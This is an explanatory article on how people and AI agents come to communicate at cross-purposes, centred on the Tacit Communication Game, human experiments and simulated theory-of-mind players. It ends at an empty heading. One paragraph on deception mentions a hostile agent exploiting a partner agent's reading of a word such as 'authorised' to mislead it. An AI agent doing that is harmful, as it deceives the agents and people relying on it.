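# Tacit communication games and cross-purpose failures between AI agents

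## What it means for two agents to communicate at cross-purposes

Two parties communicate at cross-purposes when at least one of them is mistaken about what the other is trying to achieve, without realizing it, and sends or reads signals based on that mistake. Each party can be a person or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks and deals with others on somebody's behalf).

Such an exchange can run smoothly. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare a step or take it. The assistant chooses the more serious reading and writes the letter. A second assistant, at the ministry, mistakes the letter for an order rather than a query, because official orders and queries look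 almost the same. The minister sees only a summary and interprets its lack of hedging as urgency. Every message has arrived intact and nobody has lied. But if the head of state wanted only preparations, the two offices are now working towards different ends, and neither has any reason to ask the other for clarification.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents from two organisations that exchange data in an agreed format, with a field for the deadline. The field can mean different things to the two organisations, such as the day the goods leave the warehouse for one and the day they reach the customer for the other. Each agent acts on its own reading, and nothing signals the failure. A cross-purpose failure is the loss that the parties suffer in this way. If the goods happen to leave and arrive on the same day, the two readings cause no loss and so no cross-purpose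 failure, but the agents go on interpreting the field differently.

The phrase "at cross-purposes" comes from ordinary speech. In *Misunderstanding as a Resource in Interaction*, Robles lists "talking at cross-purposes" among the English idioms for misunderstanding, and observes that such idioms suggest a mistake about a whole situation or someone's purpose more than about what a single word refers to. In *Talking at Cross-Purposes*, the linguist Tzanne (1999) used a large collection of misunderstandings, within and between cultures, to argue that differences in background do not explain them all, and that many arise as an encounter unfolds and people shift from one activity or role to another. The phrase is not an established technical term in AI research. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij put it in quotation marks when they apply it to two simulated players in *Higher-order theory of mind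 in Tacit Communication Game*.

### Misunderstanding and non-understanding

Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, distinguish two failures of understanding by whether the listener is aware of them. In non-understanding, the listener finds no interpretation of an utterance, or finds several and cannot choose between them, and knows there is a problem. In misunderstanding, the listener arrives at an interpretation that seems complete and correct but is not the one the speaker intended. A listener who knows there is a problem can ask for clarification, but one who has misunderstood sees no reason to ask, at least at first, and if nobody notices the error, the two may carry on at cross-purposes.

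In two examples, the listener hears the words correctly but mistakes the speaker's purpose. In one, a speaker says "So the meeting's on Friday" and means it as a question. The listener takes it for news and says thanks, and the speaker has to explain. In the other, a mother asks her child Russ whether he knows who is going to a meeting. Russ thinks she is about to tell him, so he asks who. He realizes that she wanted the names from him only when she replies that she doesn't know, and then he supplies them.

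Both mistakes came to light within a few turns, but others take longer. The linguist Per Linell classified misunderstandings by how visible they become. In Mustajoki's account of the scheme in *Risks of Miscommunication in Various Speech Genres*, speakers recognise an overt misunderstanding at once. They recognise a covert one gradually, when they realise that they misread each other earlier. They never recognise a latent one, though an outside observer may, or the speakers may come away with a vague feeling that something was off.

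Abbaschian gives misunderstanding a formal definition. Let M be the meaning that the speaker wanted to convey and M′ the meaning that the listener reconstructs. A misunderstanding occurs when

d(M, M′) ≥ τ,

where d measures how far apart the two meanings are and τ is the point at which the difference starts to matter, because it would lead the listener to another action, commitment or conclusion than the speaker sought. Abbaschian does not specify d or τ, so the formula puts the ideas in order but cannot yet measure anything. It leaves detection out on purpose: a misunderstanding remains one after somebody notices it. Cross-purpose communication is different in this respect. It lasts only as long as the false assumption goes unnoticed.

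Latent cases are also the hardest to study. Abbaschian notes that the evidence is strongest for misunderstandings that speakers corrected and weakest for those that went unnoticed. To find the unnoticed ones, an observer has to know what the speaker meant, which is rarely possible in ordinary conversation.

### Interests and aims

Players who communicate at cross-purposes often want the same thing, despite what the term suggests. It helps to distinguish a player's interests, which are the outcomes the player prefers, from the player's aim, which is what the player is trying to do with a particular signal or move, such as ask, warn, or send the other player to the corner square. Players have a conflict of interest when they prefer different outcomes, whether or not they know it.

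*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games by how far the players' interests align. The range runs from pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff also raises the other's, to pure conflict, where one player's gain always comes with the other's loss. Games with mixed motives fall in between. Pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and only their ranking of the outcomes counts, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

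Whether the players read each other's aims correctly is a separate matter, and this gives four combinations.

| | Each judges the other's aim correctly | At least one misjudges the other's aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests agree** | A tourist asks for a supermarket and a passer-by gives directions. | A speaker asks whether the meeting is on Friday, and the listener hears an announcement. |
| **Interests differ** | Two drivers want the same parking space, and both know it. | A driver waiting for a space lets another car past, believing that it only wants to get through. It takes the space. |

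Both rows of the right-hand column show agents at cross-purposes. The tourist example comes from *Recipient design in human communication* (Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2012). The drivers example adapts a scene in Dafoe and colleagues, where a driver waiting for a parking space would gladly let other cars pass if there were no risk of one of them taking the space.

The Friday remark shows that two agents can communicate at cross-purposes even when they share a goal, since both speakers want to get the date of the meeting straight and still misunderstand each other. De Weerd and colleagues describe a case in which two simulated players win or lose together. The Sender knows the goal and signals it, and the Receiver must act on the signal. After a wrong guess, the Sender expects the same signal to produce the same wrong move next time, but the Receiver has just ruled that move out.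 The case stretches the definition a little, since players this simple hold no view of what a partner wants. The false assumption lies in how the Sender learns, which treats the Receiver's behaviour as fixed.

Differing goals are also not enough to put two agents at cross-purposes. Two drivers who both know they want the same space are in conflict, but they understand each other. Language models can also communicate usefully when their goals conflict. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models buy resources such as wood and stone from a common pool, for projects that the partner could not see. They set the degree of conflict with a ratio, M/C, in which M is the largest reward the pair can earn together and C is the sum of what each could earn if it planned for itself alone. At a ratio of 1.0, the two best individual plans are fully compatible.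 Even at 0.5, where the best joint plan yields only half of C, talking beforehand raised the pairs' earnings from 18.0% to 63.2% of M.

At a ratio of 1.0, on the other hand, pairs that could talk still missed the best joint plan in about 30% of rounds. Not all of those misses were cross-purpose failures. Yao and colleagues found several causes, including models sticking to an early proposal or losing track of commitments between turns. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the result suggests that opposed goals don't explain every breakdown between agents.

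The last cell of the table includes deception, which can put agents at cross-purposes without a misunderstanding. When a driver signals "just passing" and then takes the space, only the waiting driver is mistaken, and that driver understood the signal exactly as the other intended. Abbaschian doesn't count deception as misunderstanding unless the listener also misreads the deceptive intent, and excludes disagreement altogether, because there the listener understands the message and rejects it. Software agents face the same danger. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the security organisation OWASP lists diverging meanings between agents as a weakness that a hostile agent could exploit. An agent that knew how its partner interprets the word "authorised" could use the word to mislead it.

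### Signals, conventions and equilibria

Game theory's standard model for exchanges of this kind is the signalling game. The Sender knows a fact that the Receiver does not, and chooses a signal. The Receiver sees the signal and chooses an action, and the payoffs depend on both the action and the fact. A convention is a link between signal and meaning that works because each player expects the other to follow it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

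Suppose a prize lies to the left or to the right, equally often, and only the Sender knows where. The Sender raises one flag or two, the Receiver picks a side, and both win if the side is right. One flag could mean left and two flags right, or the other way round. If both players use the same code, they win every time. Each code is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would make them both lose every time. If the Sender follows one code and the Receiver the other, they also lose every time, whereas blind guessing would win half the time, so a signal that the Receiver confidently misreads can be worse than no signal.

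The payoffs don't favour one code over another, and the number of possible codes grows fast. With nine places and nine signals, there are 9! = 362,880. Two players who each picked a code at random would succeed on average one time in nine, no better than guessing. Real agents run into the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of AI agents that solve mazes together, gives the example of one agent writing positions as row and column while the other reads them as column and row. Both habits are sensible, but the agents misread each other because they have no convention for choosing between them.

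People usually avoid talking at cross-purposes by relying on common ground, which is what both players know and know that they both know. But they can be wrong about how much of it they have. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) discusses a task in which one person guides another along a route using slightly different maps. The guide's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows only one. When the guide says to go to "the parked van", the follower agrees and heads for the wrong one. According to Mustajoki, people are more prone to a "common ground fallacy" the more alike they are, because they see no need to check.

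Players can also reason about each other, an ability psychologists call theory of mind and divide into orders. An order-0 player looks only for patterns in the partner's behaviour. An order-1 player attributes goals and beliefs to the partner, and an order-2 player also considers that the partner may be doing the same. In the flag game, an order-1 Receiver would ask what the Sender is trying to point out, and an order-2 Receiver would also ask how the Sender expects the Receiver to interpret it.

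### Games without words

Researchers study these abilities in two families of games with similar names. In a tacit communication game, the players may not talk, but one can send a message through actions the other sees. Much of the evidence comes from the Tacit Communication Game (TCG), a board game in which a Sender must show a Receiver where to put a token, and can do so only by moving another token. In a tacit coordination game, the players exchange no messages and gain by making matching or compatible choices. For example, two people in separate rooms might each have to pick one of ten pictures, and win only if they pick the same one. They do best to look for a focal point, an option that stands out and that each expects to stand out to the other.

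Two players who choose differently in the picture task have failed to predict each other, but strictly speaking they have not communicated at cross-purposes, because there is no signal to misread. The distinction is less clear if they play again and see each other's earlier choices, because a choice can then become a hint about the next one.

Tacit communication games take away language to expose abilities that it usually hides. In *Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication*, de Ruiter, Noordzij and colleagues (2010) explain that a Sender has to fit the message to the Receiver, and the Receiver has to work out what the Sender intends, though people often think of communication as the transmission of messages in a ready-made code. A shared language conveys so much that these abilities are hard to observe. Without one, players have to invent their signals, much as people do when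 they gesture through a window. Blokpoel and colleagues add that such games give the experimenter more control over the players' common ground.

A further problem for artificial agents is that a group of them can develop a private code during training. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* describes agents that learned by trial and error, without human data, and unavoidably picked up arbitrary conventions that made them unsuitable partners for people. When two such agents succeed together, it may be only because they learned the same code.

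Games also make latent misunderstandings easier to detect. The experimenter sets the goal and therefore knows what the Sender had to convey, even if the players never discover that they misread each other. The standard TCG, though, gives both players the same goal, so it can produce the kind of failure in the top row of the table but cannot by itself show what happens in the bottom row.

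## The Tacit Communication Game and how people play it

De Ruiter and colleagues devised the TCG, and other researchers have since adapted it for use in brain scanners and with teenagers and five-year-olds. The players share one goal in all these versions, so their failures don't come from opposed interests. Some failures are slips under time pressure, but the main difficulty is that players start with no convention linking a token's movements to a meaning and have to create one.

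### The rules

The players sit at separate screens and cannot see or hear each other. Each screen shows a board of three by three squares, and each player controls one token: a circle, a rectangle or a triangle. The goal configuration fixes the square where each token has to end up and, if the shape makes this matter, which way it has to point. Noordzij, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2010), in *Neural correlates of intentional communication*, describe the order of events:

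1. Both players see the empty board, with their tokens beside it.
2. The goal configuration appears on the Sender's screen only, and the Sender takes as long as necessary to plan.
3. The Sender presses a start button. The Sender's token appears on the centre square, where both players can see it.
4. The Sender has five seconds to move the token up, down, left or right, one square at a time, and to turn it by 90 degrees if that helps. The Receiver watches.
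5. The Receiver plans, also without a time limit, and presses a start button.
6. The Receiver has five seconds to place the other token, and the Sender watches.
7. Both players see a green mark if both tokens match the goal configuration, and a red one if they don't.

After a red mark, the Sender has seen where the Receiver's token went and knows where it should have gone, while the Receiver learns only that something was wrong.

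The shapes of the tokens determine how hard the Sender's problem is. A circle looks the same after any turn, a rectangle can lie flat or stand upright, and a triangle can point in four directions. If both players have triangles, the Sender can go to the Receiver's square, turn to the right orientation, wait a moment and move on. A Sender with a circle can mark the square in the same way but cannot show the direction by turning. A triangle has 36 possible placements, four directions on each of nine squares, and a circle standing still can only indicate which square, so the Sender has to convey the direction through movement.

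Blokpoel and colleagues ranked the combinations by expected difficulty and devoted most of their 80 rounds to the hard ones.

| Tokens (Sender's, then Receiver's) | What the Sender has to show | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, orientation irrelevant | The square | 6 |
| Same shape, different orientations | The square and the orientation, which the Sender's own token can display | 6 |
| Circle, rectangle | The square, and whether the rectangle lies or stands | 13 |
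| Rectangle, triangle | The square and one of four directions; a rectangle can show the axis but not which end | 2 |
| Circle, triangle pointing into the board | The square and one of four directions, by movement alone | 41 |
| Circle, triangle pointing off the board | The same, but with no neighbouring square in the triangle's direction | 12 |

The last row is the hardest because the most obvious way to signal a direction is to step that way, and the edge of the board blocks that step.

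### One round, move by move

Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, in *Conceptual Alignment*, give an example in which the Receiver's triangle belongs in the bottom right corner and has to point left. Suppose the Sender has a circle that belongs in the top left corner. The Sender could get there from the centre in two moves, up and left, but the Receiver would learn nothing about the triangle, so the Sender takes a longer route.

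| Moves | Where the circle ends up | Why the Sender makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Right, down | Bottom right | To reach the Receiver's square |
| None, for a moment | Bottom right | To mark this square as the Receiver's |
| Left, right | Bottom right | To show that the triangle points left |
| Up, up, left, left | Top left | To reach the Sender's own square |

The Sender has used eight moves instead of two, and all of them, with the pause, have to fit into five seconds.

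The Receiver sees one continuous path that touches seven of the nine squares. Some moves only take the circle where it has to go, and others carry a message, but they look alike. Noordzij and colleagues call the first kind instrumental actions, which change the physical situation, and the second kind communicative actions, which are meant to change what another person thinks. The Sender has to mark the communicative moves so that the Receiver can pick them out, and choose moves whose meaning the Receiver can guess.

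De Ruiter and colleagues found that players solve the first of these problems by doing things that don't bring the circle closer to its target, such as standing still or stepping left and back again. A Receiver who assumes that the Sender wants to reach a target efficiently can explain this behavior only if the Sender meant it to be noticed.

A Receiver can spot every communicative move and still get the triangle's direction wrong. Stolk and colleagues mention three codes that pairs have settled on for this direction. In some pairs, the triangle should point in the direction of the step to the side. In others, the number of back-and-forth movements gives the number of clockwise quarter turns the Receiver has to make. In others still, the Sender leaves the Receiver's square in the direction the triangle should point. If the triangle starts out pointing up, the path above means left in the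 first code, right in the second (one movement, one quarter turn) and up in the third. The same signal can also mean different things in different rounds played by the same pair.

### How often people succeed

Blokpoel and colleagues analysed 23 pairs of students and university staff, who swapped roles after every round. The pairs got 72% of rounds right on average, with individual pairs scoring between 31 and 75 out of 80. A Receiver who placed a triangle at random would be right about once in 36 rounds, so even the weakest of these pairs communicated a good deal. The average would have been slightly lower if the researchers had not left out one pair that did exceptionally badly. According to De Ruiter and colleagues, people do better when the Sender gets feedback from the Receiver, as one would expect if the players have to build their code by trial and error.

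*Sources of variability in human communicative skills* (Volman, Noordzij and Toni, 2012) separated the use of a convention from its invention by giving pairs a mixture of familiar and new problems. The 27 pairs were male students, and each student stayed Sender or Receiver throughout. The pairs first practised one type of problem until they had solved ten in a row. They then played 84 rounds, half of which used the practised type. In the other half, the Sender's token had fewer possible orientations than the Receiver's, so the old signals were no longer enough.

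The pairs solved 95% of the familiar problems and 49% of the new ones. They knew the board, the controls and each other equally well in both cases, so the difference came from the new problems requiring a signal that the players hadn't agreed on. They got better at the new problems as the session went on. The 49% understates what a pair could do once it had found a code, because the researchers moved a pair on to another combination of shapes after four correct rounds in a row.

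Volman and colleagues replayed every new problem and classified what the Sender had done.

| The Sender's signal for the orientation | Share of new problems | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None: showed the square only | 17.0% | 20% |
| Left the centre of the board in the direction of the triangle or rectangle | 3.7% | 93% |
| Left the Receiver's square in that direction | 3.2% | 91% |
| Stepped from the Receiver's square in that direction and back | 41.0% | 53% |
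| Moved in that direction and back before going to the Receiver's square | 3.9% | 93% |
| Turned a rectangle as often as the Receiver should turn | 10.0% | 39% |
| Moved along the whole row or column of the Receiver's square | 6.4% | 39% |
| Moved in a loop around the board to imitate a turn | 1.9% | 76% |
| Some other signal | 8.0% | 67% |
| No definite strategy | 4.9% | 9% |

The most popular signal, stepping out and back, worked only about half the time, while three rare ones worked in more than 90% of cases. A rare signal may come from a few pairs that had already agreed on it, whereas the popular signal's success rate probably includes many rounds in which the Receiver was still working it out. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most Senders chose badly.

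Consistency seems to have mattered more than the choice of signal. Volman and colleagues call the first three rows of the table coarse strategies and the next five refined ones. Pairs that kept to one of the two groups solved more new problems than pairs that mixed them, with a correlation of 0.66, as one would expect of a convention. But success could also have caused the consistency, since pairs have no reason to change a signal until it fails.

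A more recent experiment, reported in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), showed both players the Sender's path at a constant speed, so the Sender could not signal by pausing on a square. The Receiver knew the Sender's target from the start and had to find only a square, not an orientation. Each success earned both players ten points, minus one for every step the Sender had taken, so a clearer but longer message earned both of them less. Two groups, of 58 and 62 people, played in pairs, and each pair played 120 rounds.

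Senders most often made a visible detour into the Receiver's square and out again, doing so in 64% of rounds in one group and 55% in the other. Receivers understood this 87% and 88% of the time, respectively. Zigzagging between the Receiver's square and the one next to it worked 63% and 76% of the time. When the Sender just passed through the square on the way to somewhere else, the Receiver found it 42% and 29% of the time.

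Part of the difference comes from the layout of the board. If the Receiver's square lies on the direct route, a detour is less natural and the square is harder to pick out. Senders zigzagged or passed through more often in these rounds. Still, a path that looks like an efficient walk to the Sender's own target gives the Receiver little information about which square is theirs. Buidze and colleagues also built a computer model in which the Sender signals a square by moving in a way the Receiver would not expect.

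### Why some pairs do better than others

In the study by Volman and colleagues, one pair solved 79% of the familiar problems and none of the new ones. The Receiver never turned his token. He said afterwards that he knew he could turn it but hadn't understood that he had to. The Sender tried six ways of showing him which way to turn it. In 25 of the 42 new rounds he used the step out and back, and at other times he rotated his own rectangle or moved along a whole row.

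These two players had the same goal and saw a red mark after every one of those rounds, yet they stayed at cross-purposes to the end. The Sender kept trying new ways to convey something the Receiver wasn't looking for. The red mark couldn't show them what was wrong, because it looked the same whether the Receiver had chosen the wrong square, turned the token the wrong way or failed to see that turning mattered. Volman and colleagues excluded the pair from their averages.

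They also looked for personal traits that would explain the differences among the other 26 pairs. Pairs tended to do best when the Sender enjoyed effortful thinking, as measured by a questionnaire called the Need for Cognition Scale, and the Receiver scored high on Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. Together these two scores accounted for about 29% of the variation in success on new problems. Pairs also improved faster if the Receiver did well on Raven's test. The Receiver who never turned his token had the lowest Raven score of any participant.

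Neither empathy scores nor similarity between the two players predicted success. Among the 15 pairs that completed every questionnaire, those whose players liked rules and systems to a similar degree used refined strategies more often. With seven questionnaires and so few pairs, some of these links could be due to chance. The traits leave most of the variation unexplained, and Volman and colleagues conclude that general mental ability is unlikely to account fully for skill at the game.

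### How Senders adapt to their Receivers

People often adjust a message to the person who has to understand it, which linguists call recipient design. Newman-Norlund, Noordzij and colleagues (2009), in *Recipient design in tacit communication*, tested whether a belief about the Receiver is enough to change a Sender's signals. They told Senders that they were playing with a child or with an adult, but the same assistant played both parts, equally well and equally fast. Senders lingered longer when they believed the Receiver was a child, but only in the parts of the path that carried the message. The difference shrank as they gained experience and was related to their scores for empathy and Need for Cognition, so empathy may affect how much a Sender adapts even if it does not make a pair more successful.

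Koch, Tyborowska and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating stereotypes and factual evidence in interpersonal communication*, repeated the test with 95 seventeen-year-olds and a friendlier-looking game. The Sender moves a bird to show a squirrel which of 13 spots hides an acorn, then returns the bird to its nest. The bird can stand only in the middle of a square, and some squares contain two or three spots, so here too the Sender has to invent a signal for the exact spot. The pairs succeeded in 89.8% of rounds, compared with 7.7% expected from guessing. This success rate was higher than in the other experiments, but the partner was again an assistant to the researchers, and the bird had no separate target to reach.

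The teenagers spent an average of 32 milliseconds longer on the acorn's square when they thought they were playing with a child. The time they spent on other squares and on planning did not change. The effect was clearest at the second and third change of partner and then declined. It declined faster in teenagers who had spent more time in daycare as small children, even after the researchers accounted for family background. *Early Social Experience Predicts Referential Communicative Adjustments in Five-Year-Old Children* reported a similar link with daycare in an earlier experiment with 24 five-year-olds. Both links are correlations, so they don't prove that daycare caused the differences.

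The Senders in these experiments held a false belief about their partner's ability rather than their partner's aim. The belief did little harm and only made their signals slightly more emphatic.

It is less clear how Senders make such adjustments. They might take the Receiver's perspective and consider what that person knows and how a signal will look from the other side of the board. Or they might follow a rule of thumb, such as "be slower with children, and speed up if all goes well", without thinking about the Receiver's mind. Blokpoel and colleagues point out that the results with presumed children fit either account. They looked for a situation where the two would lead to different behaviour, and found one in how Senders respond to a mistake.

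A Receiver can choose the wrong square, the wrong orientation or both. If Senders follow simple rules, each kind of error should trigger its own correction every time it occurs. Blokpoel and colleagues considered two such rules:

- If the square was wrong, pause longer on the right square.
- If the orientation was wrong, make the back-and-forth movement (which they call a wiggle) longer or slower.

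To test the rule about pauses, they took the longest pause on the Receiver's square, p, and divided it by the average time that the token spent on each visit to another square, n. The ratio p/n measures how much the pause stands out, whatever the Sender's general speed. Because the players swapped roles after every round, they compared a Sender's round t with the same player's previous turn as Sender, round t − 2:

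change in pause = log₂[(pₜ/nₜ) / (pₜ₋₂/nₜ₋₂)].

A value of 0 means no change, and a value of 1 means that the relative length of the pause doubled. For the wiggle, they compared the average time the token spent on the neighbouring square, again as a logarithm, so a negative value means a faster wiggle. They could not test whether Senders wiggled more times after an error, because each Sender's number of wiggles hardly varied except where that number was itself the message. The p-values in the table give the probability of a result at least this far from zero if Senders had not really changed anything.

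| Receiver's error in round t − 2 | Change in pause | Change in time on the neighbouring square |
|---|---|---|
| Square only | +0.17 (p = 0.04) | −0.07 (p = 0.57) |
| Orientation only | −0.02 (p = 0.67) | +0.04 (p = 0.27) |
| Both | +0.10 (p = 0.37) | −0.13 (p = 0.03) |

After an error in the square alone, Senders made the pause about 12% longer relative to the rest of the path, as the rule requires. The rule should also apply when both square and orientation were wrong, but in that case the increase was not statistically significant. Senders' behaviour fit the rule about wiggles less well. They did not slow down after an error in orientation, and after an error in both they spent about 9% less time on the neighbouring square.

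The double errors suggest why. In the round described earlier, the Sender's circle steps from the bottom right square to the bottom middle one and back. A Receiver who mistakes the bottom middle square for the target will see a step to the right instead of the left, and will place the triangle on the wrong square, pointing the wrong way. Both errors come from confusing which end of the wiggle marks the target. Blokpoel and colleagues found that this was a typical double error. A Sender who understands it can fix it by touching the neighbouring square more briefly, which is what Senders tended to do. A longer pause on the target would also have helped, so a Sender who relied on the simple rule would not have needed another remedy.

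A defender of simple rules could add a condition to pause longer if the square was wrong and the orientation was right. Blokpoel and colleagues reject this as an ad hoc repair and argue that such conditions soon become too numerous. If a rule can depend on any combination of k cues, each present or absent, there are 2ᵏ combinations to cover, so 20 cues give more than a million. This is a good argument about everyday conversation, but it is weaker for the game, where a short list of rules could cover the only three kinds of error.

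There are also statistical reasons for some caution. Blokpoel and colleagues compared each change with zero, not with the other changes, and the pause grew after double errors too, though less reliably. Neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. The faster wiggle is the more persuasive result because it goes against the simple rule and fits a specific confusion, but the researchers came up with that explanation only after looking at the errors.

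Brain scans offer some support for perspective taking. Noordzij and colleagues compared ordinary rounds with rounds in which both players could see the goal configuration, so the Sender had nothing to communicate. In the ordinary rounds, the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region that earlier research had linked to recognising intentions, was more active in Senders while they planned a message and in Receivers while they watched one. This difference did not appear while the players were moving their tokens. Noordzij and colleagues infer that Senders use their own ability to recognise intentions to predict how the Receiver will interpret them. Blokpoel and colleagues reply that the overlap between Senders and Receivers could equally reflect ideas both players have in mind during the exchange.

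More recent evidence points the other way. In *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025) found that 40 human Receivers did as well with simulated Senders that relied on surprising moves as with those that used order-2 theory of mind. The surprising paths also looked more like those of human Senders. People may therefore be able to compose a clear message without thinking much about the Receiver's mind. Blokpoel and colleagues studied a later step, in which a Sender has seen a message fail and has to work out why.

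## How artificial players of the game come to hold conflicting beliefs

Two players who see the same message fail can draw opposite conclusions. In experiments with people, researchers have to infer those conclusions from what the players do next. De Weerd and colleagues instead programmed simulated players whose beliefs they could inspect after every round.

Both players have circles, so the Sender has to convey the Receiver's goal square but no direction. A message is a sequence of steps and pauses that starts in the centre and ends on the Sender's own goal square. As in the human game, both players learn whether a round succeeded, but only the Sender knows where the Receiver should have gone. The two players have different goal squares, each chosen from the eight around the edge, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 goal configurations. A pair plays until it has succeeded with every configuration.

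### What the players believe

The players' beliefs are tables of probabilities. For every message m and square l, an order-0 player stores a number bₘ(l). In the Sender's table, this is the probability that the Receiver will go to l after seeing m. In the Receiver's table, it is the probability that l is the right answer to m. Every entry starts at 1/9 because the players have no information that the centre never comes up.

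The order-0 Sender looks at the messages that end on its own square and picks the one with the highest bₘ(l) for the Receiver's square. The order-0 Receiver goes to the square with the highest bₘ(l) for the message it has seen, and guesses if several are tied. Afterwards, both update their entries for the message m and the square l* that the Receiver chose.

| | After a success | After a failure |
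|---|---|---|
| **Order-0 Sender** | bₘ(l*) = 1, all other squares 0 | bₘ(l*) = 1, all other squares 0 |
| **Order-0 Receiver** | bₘ(l*) = 1, all other squares 0 | bₘ(l*) = 0, the other squares scaled up to add to 1 |

The Sender's two entries are identical because it treats the Receiver as a machine. De Weerd and colleagues compare the Sender to someone learning to use a coffee machine with unlabelled buttons. If a button produces tea, that person expects tea from it next time, whether or not they wanted tea.

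An order-1 player keeps this table and also predicts its partner's behaviour by working out what it would do in the partner's place at order 0. The Sender predicts which squares an order-0 Receiver would consider best after a given message. The Receiver infers which squares would have led an order-0 Sender to choose the message it has just seen. An order-2 player makes the same kind of prediction about an order-1 partner.

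Players can also lose faith in their own reasoning. A player of order k mixes its predictions according to

Bₘ⁽ᵏ⁾(l) = cₖ · bₘ⁽ᵏ⁾(l) + (1 − cₖ) · Bₘ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(l),

where bₘ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction from order-k reasoning, Bₘ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ is the mixture of all lower orders, and cₖ, between 0 and 1, is the player's confidence in order k. Suppose the Sender's prediction left n squares open. It then calculates f = (10 − n)/9 and changes its confidence to (1 − f)cₖ + f if the Receiver chose one of those squares, or to (1 − f)cₖ if not. A prediction of one particular square gives f = 1, so a single round decides whether the Sender trusts it. The Receiver's rule is cruder. After a success, its confidence goes to 1 if order k had allowed the right square and to 0 if not. After a failure, it goes to 0 if order k had pointed to the chosen square alone.

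When several messages look equally promising, the Sender follows a preference. De Weerd and colleagues ran two sets of simulations. Senders preferred the shortest message in the first set, and the shortest message that crosses the Receiver's square in the second. The second preference is closer to what people do.

### One wrong guess

Suppose two order-0 players meet for the first time and the Sender prefers short messages. The Sender's circle belongs in the top left corner and the Receiver's in the top right. The Sender sends UP-LEFT. The Receiver has never seen this message, guesses the bottom right corner, and both players learn that the round has failed.

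The Sender now assigns probability 1 to the Receiver answering UP-LEFT with the bottom right corner. The Receiver assigns that corner probability 0 and each of the other eight squares 1/8. Both players have followed their rules correctly and want the same outcome, but they hold opposite beliefs about what UP-LEFT will do.

The conflicting beliefs cause problems in later rounds. If the Receiver's square is the top right corner again, the Sender avoids UP-LEFT, although its chance of working has risen from 1/9 to 1/8. If the Receiver's square is the bottom right corner and the Sender's is still the top left, the Sender uses UP-LEFT with complete confidence, and the Receiver goes to any square except the bottom right. If it goes to the middle left square, the Sender then reserves UP-LEFT for that square, which the Receiver has just ruled out as well.

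A failed message therefore keeps failing, and the pair makes progress only when the Sender tries a new one and the Receiver happens to guess right. The Receiver guesses a new message correctly one time in nine, so new messages alone should lead to eight failures per goal configuration on average, and repeats of failed messages add to that number. In the simulations, pairs of order-0 players failed 771 times before they had mastered all 56 configurations, or almost 14 times per configuration.

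### How an order-1 Receiver avoids the conflict

An order-1 Receiver can make the same wrong guess and learn something different from it. It reasons as if it were an order-0 Sender that had just seen UP-LEFT lead to the bottom right corner. In that position, it would send UP-LEFT again only to direct the Receiver to that corner. So the next time it sees UP-LEFT, it goes to the bottom right, which is correct if the Sender is order-0.

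The Receiver still doesn't know what the Sender meant the first time, and it doesn't need to. The failed round has given the pair a working signal for a different square. The Receiver can also rule out that square when it sees a new message. If the Sender now tries LEFT-UP, the target can't be the bottom right corner, because the Sender would have used UP-LEFT for that.

The table shows the average number of failed rounds before a pair had mastered every configuration, over 20,000 repetitions.

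| Sender | Receiver | Sender prefers short messages | Sender prefers short messages that cross the Receiver's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Order 0 | 771.3 | 776.4 |
| Order 1 | Order 0 | 220.6 | 224.8 |
| Order 2 | Order 0 | 258.3 | 249.2 |
| Order 0 | Order 1 | 49.4 | 6.8 |
| Order 1 | Order 1 | 139.1 | 84.6 |
| Order 2 | Order 1 | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| Order 0 | Order 2 | 290.3 | 108.9 |
| Order 1 | Order 2 | 107.5 | 12.9 |
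| Order 2 | Order 2 | 144.2 | 0.0 |

Order-1 reasoning helps the Sender less than it helps the Receiver. An order-1 Sender predicts that an order-0 Receiver will try a different square after a failure, so it can repeat UP-LEFT and let the Receiver work through the remaining squares. A player who tries nine squares in random order makes four mistakes on average before finding the right one, or 224 over 56 configurations, which is very close to the simulated result. By contrast, an order-1 Receiver paired with an order-0 Sender makes less than one mistake per configuration.

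### Why two order-1 players get in each other's way

Two order-1 players, who both reason about each other, failed 139 times. That was almost three times as often as an order-0 Sender with an order-1 Receiver, where only the Receiver reasons about its partner.

After the same wrong guess, in which UP-LEFT led the Receiver to the bottom right corner, the order-1 Sender expects the Receiver to try another square, so it sends UP-LEFT again to indicate the top right. The order-1 Receiver expects the Sender to use UP-LEFT only for the bottom right, so it goes back there. Each wrongly assumes that its partner is order-0. This is the reverse of the order-0 pair's mismatch, in which the Sender expected the Receiver to repeat its answer and the Receiver changed it.

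The players eventually resolve this conflict by adjusting their confidence in their own reasoning. The Receiver used order-1 reasoning to predict a single square and was wrong, so its confidence drops to 0 and it returns to order-0 reasoning. The Sender's prediction had left eight squares open, so f = 2/9 and its confidence falls by only 22%. The players' orders of reasoning are now compatible, but the pair has already lost rounds, and later rounds can shift their confidence again.

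In this model, a player does best by reasoning exactly one order deeper than its partner. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that an order-1 Sender would be better off ignoring its theory of mind when the Receiver uses its own.

### When order 2 helps

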